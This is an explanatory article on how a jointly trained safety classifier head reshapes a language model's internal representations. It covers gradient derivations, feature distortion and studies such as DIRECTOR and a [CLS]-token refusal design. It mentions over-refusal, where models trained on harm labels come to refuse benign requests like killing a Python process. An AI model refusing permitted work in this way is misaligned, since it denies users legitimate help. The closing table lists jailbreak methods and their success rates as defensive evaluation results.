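# How a jointly trained classifier head changes a generative model's internal representations

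## Classifier heads, shared backbones and joint training

A classifier head is a small output layer added to a neural network that already produces another output. In a large language model, the main output is text, and the head returns a label, such as whether a request is harmful. Both outputs depend on the same internal computation, so when a developer trains them together, the head's classification errors change weights that are also used to generate text. The effect on the model's internal representations, the vectors that encode the text so far, is not obvious.

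A developer fine-tuning a chat model (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) might add an output that classifies requests as unsafe or not. This lets the service screen requests without the cost of running a second model. The developer would also like to know whether the chat model is still the same after this training. The answer depends on how the classifier head connects to the rest of the network and on what "the same" means.

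### Tokens, hidden states and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) treat all the hidden states for one input as a single block of numbers with dimensions layers × tokens × d. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, d is 4,096.

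The backbone is the set of layers that all outputs share. The language-model head sits on top of it and multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A linear classifier head does much less. It takes a hidden state h and computes

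p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a vector of d learned weights, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, b is a learned offset, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability of the label. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use this form to flag invented names, dates and citations token by token as a model writes. The head has only d + 1 parameters. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, fitted a head with 897 parameters on a small Qwen model, and on Llama-3.1-8B it would have 4,097. Nearly all of the classifier's ability therefore has to come from the hidden states. The vector w defines a direction, and the head measures how far h lies along it, so p stays the same if h moves at right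 angles to w.

The developer also has to decide whether the label "unsafe" describes the request or the reply, because the two can differ. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declined. A classifier for harmful requests correctly scored the hidden state at 0.998, and a classifier for unsafe replies, using the same layer, correctly scored it at 0.069.

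### The joint loss

Training adjusts weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures error. Joint training lowers the sum of two:

L = L_gen + λ·L_cls

L_gen, the generation loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the language-model head gave to the actual next token, averaged over the training text. L_cls, the classification loss, is usually binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p when the true label is "unsafe" and −log(1 − p) when it is "safe", where p is the classifier head's predicted probability of "unsafe". The auxiliary weight λ sets how much L_cls contributes to the total loss. Both losses depend on the backbone's weights, so both contribute to the gradient used to update those weights, which is computed with the chain rule.

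Several papers use the same formula under different names. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) trained a dialogue model on L_LM + γ·L_class, alternating between batches of ordinary and labeled text. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their method, PreSafe, trains a linear head to match refusal probabilities from a separate small classifier, then discards the head. The head's loss can therefore affect the final model only through changes to the backbone, which makes PreSafe an unusually clear example of how a classifier head changes a model's internal representations.

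Obeso and colleagues write the sum as (1 − λ_reg)·L_probe + λ_reg·L_reg, with λ_reg at 0.01 in most experiments and ordinary next-token loss as the usual L_reg. Dividing by 0.01 gives the formula above with λ = 99. Their goal is detection, and they use the generation loss as a regularizer. Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare without knowing the typical sizes of the two losses.

Setting λ to zero leaves ordinary fine-tuning, which also changes a model. Isolating the head's effect therefore requires comparing runs at λ = 0 and λ > 0 on the same data. Chen and colleagues made this comparison, but they scored it by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Because this score measures the model's outputs, it gives only indirect evidence about its hidden states.

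### Four ways to add the label

XSTest is a test set that pairs harmless prompts containing alarming words with harmful prompts. It includes "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" A developer who wants the first labeled "safe" and the second "unsafe" has four main ways to get those labels.

The most cautious option is a frozen probe. The developer runs both requests through the finished model, saves the hidden states, and fits w and b to the saved vectors, which leaves the backbone unchanged. Meyoyan and Del Corro sometimes computed the hidden states once and trained their classifiers from the stored copies. The technique began as a diagnostic; *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to 2016 work by Alain and Bengio on what a linear classifier can decode from a network's internal states. A developer who wants to train the head during fine-tuning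 can use a stop-gradient, so that the head takes the hidden states as input but its error signal doesn't reach the backbone. The generation loss still changes the backbone during this training.

Training a classifier head together with LoRA adapters lets the classifier's loss change the model's hidden states. The adapters leave each original weight matrix W fixed and add a small trainable update ΔW, so the model computes with W + ΔW. Obeso and colleagues put adapters in every layer below their head and found that this improved detection. To limit changes to the model's behavior, they also had to add either next-token loss or a KL penalty, which increases as the next-token probabilities move away from the original model's. Their linear probe without adapters needed no such term. Removing the adapters restores the original model but also removes the features on which the head was trained.

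An adapter can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But*, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) trained a safety adapter for the open model Mistral-7B on example responses, without a classifier head. Unsafe responses on their test set fell from 50% to 3%, but the score on a general knowledge test also fell.

In the third arrangement, which DIRECTOR uses, the error signal reaches every weight of the backbone. DIRECTOR's classifier head is larger than the linear one above because it scores every candidate next token at once. During generation, the system multiplies these scores by the language-model head's probabilities. If a user asks such a model how to kill a person, the classifier head can make a harmful next word less likely, and joint training may also have changed the backbone so that the language-model head already gives that word a lower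 probability.

The last option needs no new layer. The developer adds training examples in which the request is followed by the word "unsafe", and the language-model head learns to predict that word. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes this format for the company's safety classifier, where the first line of the output must read "safe" or "unsafe". *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) computes its classification loss from the probabilities of a few such tokens. Avoiding a new head does not in itself mean that training changes the backbone less, because the label loss is now a next-token loss and reaches the backbone by the same path as any other.

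Several developers have built both classifiers that write their verdicts and classifiers that use a separate head for the same task. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one version that writes its verdict and another with a token-level head that can flag a reply partway through. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that HaloGuard's developers switched from a written label to a linear head for the same reason and removed the language-model head. Such a model can no longer generate text, so it can show how well a head classifies but not what joint training does to a generator.

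### What it means for the model to change

A claim that joint training "changed the model" can refer to the weights, hidden states or written output, and these can change separately.

Weight changes are the easiest to measure but the hardest to interpret. For each weight matrix, Chen and colleagues divided the size of the change by the size of the original. The largest relative changes were in the matrices that expand each token's vector inside the feed-forward blocks, mostly in the deeper layers, and they attribute this pattern to the linear head. But they compared the trained model with the original model rather than with a λ = 0 run, so the changes they measured include the effects of ordinary fine-tuning as well as those of the head. A more basic problem is that many weights can change without altering what a block computes, as happens when the units inside a feed-forward block are reordered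 together with their connections.

Real training runs can come close to that. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared hidden states in several base models (models before any chat training) with those in versions that others had trained further. For the versions trained by reinforcement learning, the cosine between old and new hidden states on the same prompt was at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction. Hidden states changed much more in models fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning, with cosines between 0.79 and 0.96.

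Hidden states can also change without changing the generated text. If the program always picks the most probable token, the reply will be identical as long as the same token remains most probable at every step.

A classifier head can also change a model's output without changing its internal representations. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora and colleagues trained one version with the backbone frozen, so its hidden states for any given text were the same as the original model's. A separate safety classifier passed 77.5% of this version's replies to toxic prompts, against 60.7% for the original model, because the head's scores still influenced the choice of words. When the error signal could also reach the backbone, the figure rose to 90.3%. More than half of the total gain was therefore possible without changing the backbone, so safer replies alone are not enough to show that the representations changed.

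### Readable is not the same as used

If a classifier labels hidden states accurately, those states contain the information it needs, but the model may not use that information when it generates text. Chrabąszcz and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge the safety of prompts, and it identified 84% of the unsafe ones in their test set. When asked to answer instead, the same model produced unsafe responses about half the time.

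Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compared the base version of Llama-3-8B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on a fixed refusal sentence and one on explanations specific to each request. The three models refused 224, 315 and 352 of 520 harmful prompts, respectively. Yet linear probes distinguished harmful from benign prompts with about 99.7% accuracy in all three models, at early, middle and final layers. Zhang and colleagues caution that this accuracy may be misleading because the harmful and benign prompts came from different datasets. A probe could score well by detecting differences in topic or phrasing.

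*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the concept, and that later layers may never use the information the probe decodes. Checking for either problem requires intervening on the hidden states. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an intervention in which the features behind a probe's predictions overlapped only weakly with those that drove the model's answers.

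### The safety signal that is already there

A linear probe can read something about harmfulness, beyond the prompt's vocabulary, from a backbone that has not been trained on a safety label. Tsatsos trained linear probes on four frozen base models, which had not gone through chat or safety training, and tested them on kinds of prompt that the probes had not seen. On XSTest, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts, the probes beat a classifier that saw only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, the chance of scoring a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one.

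The signal is also fairly robust to further training of these models. That training rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC of the old probes on XSTest, without refitting, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

The quality of the signal varies a good deal with the test. On a second set of prompts, the margin over the text-only classifier shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sound harmful but are benign. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) report F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with 100% as perfect) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three safety datasets from a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. The 99% comes from a dataset from which they removed the adversarial prompts, leaving only plainly worded ones. Their classifier is also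 a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, so the scores don't show that a linear head would do as well. Meyoyan and Del Corro came closer to testing a linear head. They pooled the hidden states of a frozen chat model into one vector and put a linear layer on top, using about 3,000 parameters in all. This classifier reached an F1 of 82.8% on the dataset it was trained on and 53.3% on a different one.

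So a safety head need not create the concept of harm. The model already has a rough direction for it, which partly tracks how alarming a request sounds, and joint training can sharpen or move that direction. But this may also affect the rest of the model. Training on the labels and training on the text may push the shared weights in opposing directions, so that improving one task worsens the other, which is called gradient conflict. The hidden states may also lose variety, because training on a yes-or-no label encourages separation between the two classes but not differences within each. The extreme case is representation collapse. Harmfulness may also become entangled with related concepts such as violent vocabulary, so that the model starts to refuse the question about the Python process.

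## How the classifier's error signal changes the hidden states

Gradient conflict, representation collapse and entanglement all start when the classifier's error reaches a hidden state. For a linear head, the gradient at that hidden state has a simple form, which shows in what direction and how strongly each training example pushes it.

### The gradient at one hidden state

Let z = w·h + b be the head's score, so that p = σ(z), and let y be 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one. Both cases of the classification loss then fit in one formula:

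L_cls = −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

The chain rule gives its derivative with respect to h as a product of three factors:

∂L_cls/∂p = (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), ∂p/∂z = p(1 − p), ∂z/∂h = w

The terms p(1 − p) cancel, and multiplying by λ leaves

∂(λ·L_cls)/∂h = λ(p − y)w

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so an unsafe example pushes h in the direction of w and a safe example pushes it the opposite way. All examples push along this same line, whatever their topic, language or length. The strength of the push is λ·|p − y|·‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The push is close to its maximum when the classifier is confidently wrong, and it fades as the classifier becomes confident and correct. For an unsafe request, it is 50 times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

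The line itself turns during training, because the loss also has a gradient with respect to w, equal to λ(p − y)h.

The generation loss can push the same hidden state in many more directions than the classifier loss can. Leaving aside the normalization step before the language-model head, its gradient at the last layer is Uᵀ(π − e), where U is the head's matrix, π is the vector of next-token probabilities, and e has a 1 for the actual next token and 0 elsewhere. This gradient is a sum of the rows of U, each weighted by the error on its token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports that 95–99% of the gradient's norm disappears at this step, because an error with one entry per vocabulary token has to fit into the d dimensions of the hidden state. The harm to learning may be much smaller than that figure suggests. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026), halving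 the number of directions open to the gradient in a small model raised its validation loss only from 5.97 to 6.03. Comparing the two losses by gradient size alone can therefore be misleading.

### Training changes weights, not hidden states

The model recomputes h from its weights every time it reads a text, so an optimizer can't adjust h directly. It changes the weights θ, and h changes as a result. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state h(x) with respect to θ, and let η be the step size. One step on example x changes the weights by −ηλ(p − y)·J(x)ᵀw. For any other input x′, the hidden state then changes by approximately

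Δh(x′) ≈ −ηλ(p − y)·K(x′, x)·w, where K(x′, x) = J(x′)J(x)ᵀ

K is a d × d matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel. Its entries are large when the weights that affect h(x) also affect h(x′). *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) splits the change in the same way, into a kernel that usually varies slowly, a direction set by the head, and an "energy" set by the gap between label and prediction. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) applies this formula to transformer classifiers.

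An update on "How can I kill a person?" therefore also shifts the hidden states for "How can I kill a Python process?" Let x and x′ be the input vectors for the harmful and harmless questions. In a linear model, h = Bx for some matrix B, and K is the number x′·x times the identity matrix. If both vectors have length 1 and x′·x is 0.8, the harmless question's hidden state moves toward "unsafe" 80% as far as the harmful one's. If the training data also include the harmless question, labeled "safe", its error produces an update in the opposite direction. When the two errors are equally large, the combined update to B is proportional to w(x − x′)ᵀ, so what the questions share cancels and the update depends only on their difference.

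Without such pairs, the shared part also moves, which can cause over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a kernel formula of this kind to study over-refusal, and *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) uses one to study how learning one next-token prediction changes others.

In a deep network, K is generally not a multiple of the identity matrix, so K·w can point in a different direction from w. As a result, h may not move along w, even for the example that produced the update, although the gradient at h lies exactly along w.

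### A worked example

A small example shows what a single push does. It treats h as free, meaning that gradient descent can move this one hidden state directly and without affecting any other. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and let

h = (1, 0.5), w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0, y = 1, λ = 0.1, η = 1

The score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, which gives p = σ(1) ≈ 0.731. The request is unsafe, so y = 1 and the error p − y is −0.269. The step adds 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.0269 times w to h, which becomes about (1.016, 0.522). Since w has length 1, h moves by 0.027. The head's score rises to 1.027 and p rises to 0.736.

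The push weakens as the step is repeated with w fixed. It takes about 180 steps to bring p to 0.95 and about 1,000 to bring it to 0.99. The push never reaches zero, because p never reaches 1.

The effect on the text depends on how the language-model head computes token scores from h. The odds between two candidate tokens depend on the difference between their scores. Suppose that for one pair of tokens, this difference is the component of h along (0.8, −0.6), a direction at right angles to w. The step leaves the difference at 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the odds stay the same. For another pair, the difference might be the component of h along (0.6, 0.8), the same direction as w. The step raises that difference from 1 to 1.027, which raises the odds in favor of the first token by 2.7%.

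### When the features change but the text does not

Adding the same number to every token's score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between scores. If u_a and u_b are the rows of U for tokens a and b, moving h by a distance δ along a unit vector w changes the difference between their scores by δ(u_a − u_b)·w. Moving h along w therefore changes none of these differences if w is orthogonal to every vector u_a − u_b.

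Real models come close to having such directions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that U in GPT-2 Small almost ignores the dozen or so directions it amplifies least, even though its 50,257 rows, one per token, are far more than it needs to use all 768 dimensions.

Movement in those directions can still affect the text through the normalization step, which divides the hidden state by its overall size before U is applied. Adding length in an ignored direction therefore shrinks the components in the other directions. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work this way, changing the model's confidence with little effect on which token ranks first. In the worked example, the length of h grows from 1.118 to 1.142, so a normalization step would reduce the otherwise unchanged difference of 0.5 by about 2%.

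A change to the hidden state that has a small effect on the scores can also have a large effect on the prediction. The weakest 5% of directions in U make up what *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), following earlier work, calls the "dark space". In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) replaced the hidden state's component in these directions with its average, in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The scores moved less than under random changes of the same length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average. Xu attributes this to these directions carrying much of the difference between the leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". However, the total change in prediction exceeded the random one in only 47% to 68% of documents,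 depending on the model.

A head can therefore change features without changing the text if the resulting movement of h, which is K·w rather than w, doesn't change the logit differences between plausible next tokens and barely changes the length of h. This must hold for each text separately, because the plausible tokens change from one position to the next. The condition applies to movement at the last layer. If the head reads an earlier layer, the layers in between can turn a movement that wouldn't affect the text into one that does, or the reverse.

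### Which layers and tokens receive the signal

A head at layer k computes its score from hidden states that don't depend on later layers, so the classification loss sends gradients only to the weights of layers up to k. The later layers still receive altered inputs, and in joint training the generation loss can adapt their weights to those inputs. Obeso and colleagues place their head 95% of the way up the network by default, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the classification loss can train nearly the whole backbone.

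The layers that receive the signal change by different amounts. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured hidden states before and after fine-tuning in 15 models. In 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, layers closer to the output changed more. This could be because layers near the loss receive larger updates, so Billa rescaled every layer's update to the same relative size after each step. The pattern remained in 10 of 12 tests on models that run attention and feed-forward blocks one after the other, but in only 2 of 8 on models that run them side by side. Larger updates therefore explain only part of the pattern.

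Chen and colleagues attributed PreSafe's deep-layer weight changes to its linear head. Billa's results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning could produce a similar concentration of changes in the deep layers, since none of Billa's runs used a new, randomly initialized head. However, Billa measured hidden states rather than weights.

The way the head reads the tokens also matters. Take a request of 20 tokens:

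- A last-token head reads only the final hidden state, which receives the whole push λ(p − y)w.
- A mean-pooled head averages the 20 hidden states first. Each one receives a twentieth of the push, in the same direction, whether its token is "kill" or "the".
- A per-token head makes 20 predictions. Each hidden state receives a push based on its own error, so neighboring tokens can move in opposite directions.

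When a label covers a whole phrase, a per-token loss applies it to every token in the phrase. If only the final digits in "born in 2002" are wrong, the loss still pushes the hidden states for "born" and "in" toward "invented". Obeso and colleagues therefore add a second loss that uses only the highest-scoring token in each phrase, so it directly pushes only that token's hidden state. They shift gradually from the first loss to the second during training, so every token gets a signal early on and the highest-scoring tokens get most of it later.

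The hidden state at the last prompt token determines the first token of the reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier evidence that this first token largely determines whether a model refuses. A safety head that reads the last prompt token at the final layer therefore sends its error signal directly to the hidden state that most influences refusal. A mean-pooled head sends most of its direct error signal to positions where the next token is part of the user's request.

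The classifier's gradient also reaches earlier tokens indirectly, because attention builds the last token's hidden state at layer k from the hidden states of all earlier tokens at layer k − 1. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, studied this path for next-token losses by removing the part of the gradient that runs from later positions to earlier ones. On an artificial task that rewards computing values before they are needed, ordinary transformers reached a loss below 0.1, while those trained without the cross-position gradient stayed near 1. Removing this gradient hurt performance only slightly in language models the size of GPT-2, but more in larger ones such as Pythia-2.8B.

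A safety loss at the end of a request can therefore train the model to compute information about harm at a word such as "kill", several tokens before the position the head reads. It is harder to say how much this happens with a classification loss, because Wu and colleagues trained only on prediction at every position.

### Feature distortion by an untrained head

The worked example assumed that w already pointed in a useful direction, but a new head usually starts with random weights. Its large early errors therefore produce large gradients in the backbone when w is least informative.

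Work on image classifiers made it well known that training a new head together with a pretrained network can distort the network's features. In 2022, the usual advice was to attach a randomly initialized head and train everything together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan et al., 2022) showed that this can make a classifier perform worse on unfamiliar data than leaving the backbone frozen.

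Their argument uses a linear model with prediction v·Bx, where B holds the pretrained features and v is the head. For a squared error on one example (x, y), the gradient with respect to B is

2(v·Bx − y)·v·xᵀ

This update changes the features of inputs that overlap with the training examples, but it leaves Bx unchanged for any input orthogonal to all of them. The head adapts to the new features of the training inputs, so it no longer fits the features that did not change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

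They proved that if the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts out random, the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. The bound grows with the mismatch between the initial head and the ideal one. With perfect features, a frozen probe has no such error. Starting the head at w = 0 removes the first random change to the features, since λ(p − y)w is then zero, but the theorem covers this case too because the head still has to move a long way, and the features change as it does.

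The remedy follows from the proof. Kumar and colleagues first train the head on the frozen backbone, then train both together. They compared the three methods on ten shifts in the data, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs. The average accuracies were:

| Training method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Head only, backbone frozen | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Everything at once, random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
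| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On one animal dataset, training everything at once moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The gap between the two, which is central to the theory, was only about 12%. Training the head first cut both distances to about 0.001.

The advantage of a frozen backbone also depends on good pretrained features and a large shift between the training and test data. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning beat the frozen probe on the shifted animal images by 71% to 66%. Full fine-tuning also did better when the new test images closely resembled the training data.

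### Later tests of head-first training

Ren and colleagues questioned the assumption that pretrained features are already close to ideal. If the head reaches perfect training accuracy before the backbone starts to learn, the error p − y is almost zero and the features barely adapt. In their image experiments, the best results often came from training the head first but stopping before it converged. When the head was not trained first, its direction changed a lot in the first steps, so the features moved in inconsistent directions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a larger head can prolong this phase because it takes longer to settle.

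Tomihari and Sato studied the same question in language using RoBERTa, a transformer that classifies text but isn't built to generate it. Features again changed less after head-first training. Tomihari and Sato attributed this both to the smaller errors and to the head's weights, which grow much larger when the head is trained alone. On one dataset, the norm of these weights rose from about 1 to 25.

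When w is longer, a smaller change in h produces the same change in score. Doubling w in the worked example to (1.2, 1.6) raises p to 0.881. The next step moves h by 0.024 instead of 0.027, but raises the score by 0.048 instead of 0.027. Tomihari and Sato tested this by rescaling the head before fine-tuning, and found that larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. Larger heads can also make the classifier overconfident, but dividing its scores by a constant afterwards can correct this.

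LoRA adapters don't avoid the problem. On a dataset of sentence pairs, adapters trained with a new head moved the features by 10.6 on average, compared with 4.6 when the head was trained first. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that randomly initialized heads also harm reward models.

More recent results suggest that training the head first may not fully prevent distortion of the existing features. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied a small network that already has 20 useful features and must learn one more, in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Training the head first only delayed the distortion, which ended up about as large as with ordinary fine-tuning. While the new feature is missing, the head compensates by giving the old ones the wrong weights.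 The old features then shift as the head corrects those weights. Training the backbone much more slowly than the head, or penalizing movement away from its starting weights, kept the old features nearly intact.

Kumar and colleagues had found the reverse on their animal dataset, where head-first training beat both alternatives. The difference may come from the task, because Boursier and Flammarion's network has to learn something its features lack. A safety head on a chat model is probably closer to Kumar and colleagues' case, at least for plainly worded requests, because the backbone already separates those well.

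Evidence from other fields is mixed. *RINO* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, found that training the head first made results more consistent between runs but didn't raise the best accuracy. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), full fine-tuning did worse than a probe on the frozen model in 28 of 109 conditions. It lowered one brain-signal model's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions and raised another's in 19 of 25. The paper attributes the losses to randomly initialized heads but didn't test training the head first.

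An experiment on a generative language model suggests that fine-tuning can change features harmfully even without a new head. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes fine-tuning Pythia-160M on facts about invented people and places, then asking it questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy was 0.222 on people whose facts the model had never combined. Keeping the hidden states close to their original values during training raised it to between 0.244 and 0.291, depending on the layer, and pulling them toward the hidden states of a better pretrained copy raised it further, to 0.403.

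These experiments don't measure how a randomly initialized safety head affects a chat model while a generation loss trains the same weights. The generation loss should discourage changes that make the training text less likely, but it doesn't directly protect features that the text doesn't use. Training the head first is a precaution that takes little compute, but it also weakens the classifier's influence on the backbone, because a well-trained head has little error to pass back. That suits a developer who only wants a label, but it works against methods such as PreSafe, which add the head to change the backbone.

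## Language models trained jointly with a safety classifier

PreSafe, DIRECTOR (2022) and a 2025 design that gives the classifier its own special token are among the few experiments that trained a safety classifier and a text generator through the same weights. After training, DIRECTOR multiplies the classifier's scores into the next-word probabilities at every step, the 2025 design can interrupt a reply based on the classifier's output, and PreSafe discards the classifier head. This difference matters because a classifier that takes part in generation can make replies safer without changing the backbone, as DIRECTOR's frozen version showed.

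### A classifier that scores every candidate word

Arora and colleagues built DIRECTOR on BlenderBot, a dialogue model with about 400 million weights, pretrained on Reddit conversations. A 22-layer encoder processes the conversation so far, and a decoder with only two layers generates the reply. Both heads are attached to the decoder. The classifier head has the same shape as the language-model head, with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, but it passes each score through a separate sigmoid to estimate the probability that the reply would still be acceptable with that token added.

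The language-model head continued to train on Reddit conversations, while the classifier head trained on comments labeled toxic or harmless, many of them from Wikipedia. The two sources had equal weight in the data, and the classification loss had a weight of 0.2 in the best safety model. A labeled comment provides a label only for the token its writer used at each position, so the classifier's outputs for all other tokens at that position get no training. One variant trains those outputs toward 0.5, which raised the share of safe replies from 90.3% to 93.3%.

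To choose the next token x, the system combines the two heads:

P(x) = P_LM(x) · P_class(x)^γ / Z

P_LM is the language-model head's probability, P_class is the classifier's, and Z makes the results sum to 1. The exponent γ can differ from the loss weight used in training, and Arora and colleagues set it to 5 for the safety task. With γ at 5, a token that the classifier scores at 0.5 has its probability divided by 32 relative to a token scored at 1.

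They also trained classifier heads against contradictions and repetition, the latter on GPT-2 Medium, and tested a frozen backbone on those tasks as well as on safety:

| Measure | Original model | Frozen backbone | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that pass a safety classifier | 60.7% | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Replies that pass a contradiction classifier | 77.0% | 91.4% | 92.1% |
| Repetition score (lower is better) | 74.8 | 34.3 | 22.9 |

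Training the backbone added 12.8 of the 29.6 points gained on safety, but less than one of the 15.1 points gained on contradictions. Arora and colleagues don't explain the difference. BlenderBot's hidden states may already have contained most of the information a linear head needs to detect a contradiction, leaving little for the backbone to learn.

Arora and colleagues attribute the weaker safety result with a frozen backbone to a weaker classifier. If they are right, joint training changed the hidden states in a way the classifier could use, because a linear head of fixed size can do better only if its inputs improve. This doesn't imply that the language-model head became less likely to produce toxic words. Testing that would require scoring the jointly trained model's replies with γ = 0, which switches the classifier off during generation, and the main comparison doesn't include this setting.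 They also mention preliminary experiments in which a classifier with extra layers of its own became more accurate, so some of the advantage of joint training may come from additional classifier capacity.

In some experiments, the language-model head's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose slightly after joint training. Arora and colleagues presume this happened because two tasks shared the same decoder weights, and suggest that the increase might disappear in larger models. The quality of the replies hardly changed. Their word overlap with human replies in harmless conversations, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.159 for the original model, 0.157 with the frozen backbone and 0.156 after joint training. The frozen version can't have lost any ability to predict text, so most of this small drop probably comes from the way the system combines the heads.

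The DIRECTOR models were safest when γ was low in training, where it weights the classifier's loss, and high in generation, where it is the exponent on the classifier's scores. However, reply quality fell steadily as the exponent rose.

The safety classifier that graded the replies had trained on much the same data as DIRECTOR's own head, so it might make the same errors. In a separate check, human judges rated 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies safe (71%), against 54 of 150 (36%) from the original model. The judges' figure for DIRECTOR is lower than the classifier's 90%, but the gain of 35 points is at least as large as the one the classifier measured. The judges also preferred DIRECTOR's reply 67 times and the original's 17 times, with 66 ties. A version with three billion weights improved by a similar amount, from 56.1% to 86.2% on the classifier's measure.

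### A separate token for the verdict

In DIRECTOR, both heads use the same hidden state. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that this can hurt both tasks. They instead place a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input, and the classifier head uses only that token's hidden state. The idea comes from BERT, an earlier transformer widely used to classify text.

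A token in a language model normally receives information only from the tokens before it, so a [CLS] token at the front would have nothing to classify. Li and Kim change the attention mask, the table that sets which tokens can draw on which others. During fine-tuning, [CLS] draws on the request but not on the reply, and the reply's tokens can draw on [CLS]. The request's tokens can't, so for any given weights their hidden states are exactly the same as they would be without [CLS].

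The mask separates the hidden states, but the two tasks still share weights. The classifier loss has gradient λ(p − y)w at the last hidden state of [CLS]. Attention computes that state from the request's hidden states in lower layers, using the same matrices that process ordinary text, so the gradient flows back through those states and matrices. The mask can make K(x′, x) in the kernel formula smaller, but there is no reason to expect it to be zero. During fine-tuning, the generation loss also shapes the hidden states at [CLS], because the reply draws on them.

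Li and Kim kept λ small to limit the damage to generation. They set it to 0.01 in an optional first stage, which continued pretraining on Wikipedia text labeled by another safety model, and to 0.01 or 0.1 in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data were 29,600 examples, half harmful and half benign. The replies to the harmful examples were refusals and explanations. Li and Kim used both stages for the Llama-2-7B base model but only fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already a chat model.

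If the classifier labels the request malicious, the program inserts the opening words of a refusal and the model continues from there. The program can also repeat the classification as the reply grows. If the verdict changes to malicious and stays that way for three checks in a row, the program inserts the refusal opening at that point. If the checks become less frequent as the reply gets longer, they add less than 20% to the number of tokens processed.

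The fine-tuned Mistral-7B refused nearly everything in the tests. AdvBench and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful requests, and the other names are jailbreaks, methods for getting around a model's refusals:

| Attack success rate | Mistral-7B-Instruct | With classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, direct | 42.3% | 0.2% |
| AdvBench, Prefill | 92.1% | 0.4% |
| HEx-PHI, direct | 49.7% | 1.2% |
| HEx-PHI, Prefill | 90.9% | 2.1% |
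| AutoDAN | 76.5% | 2.9% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepInception | 82.0% | 10.0% |

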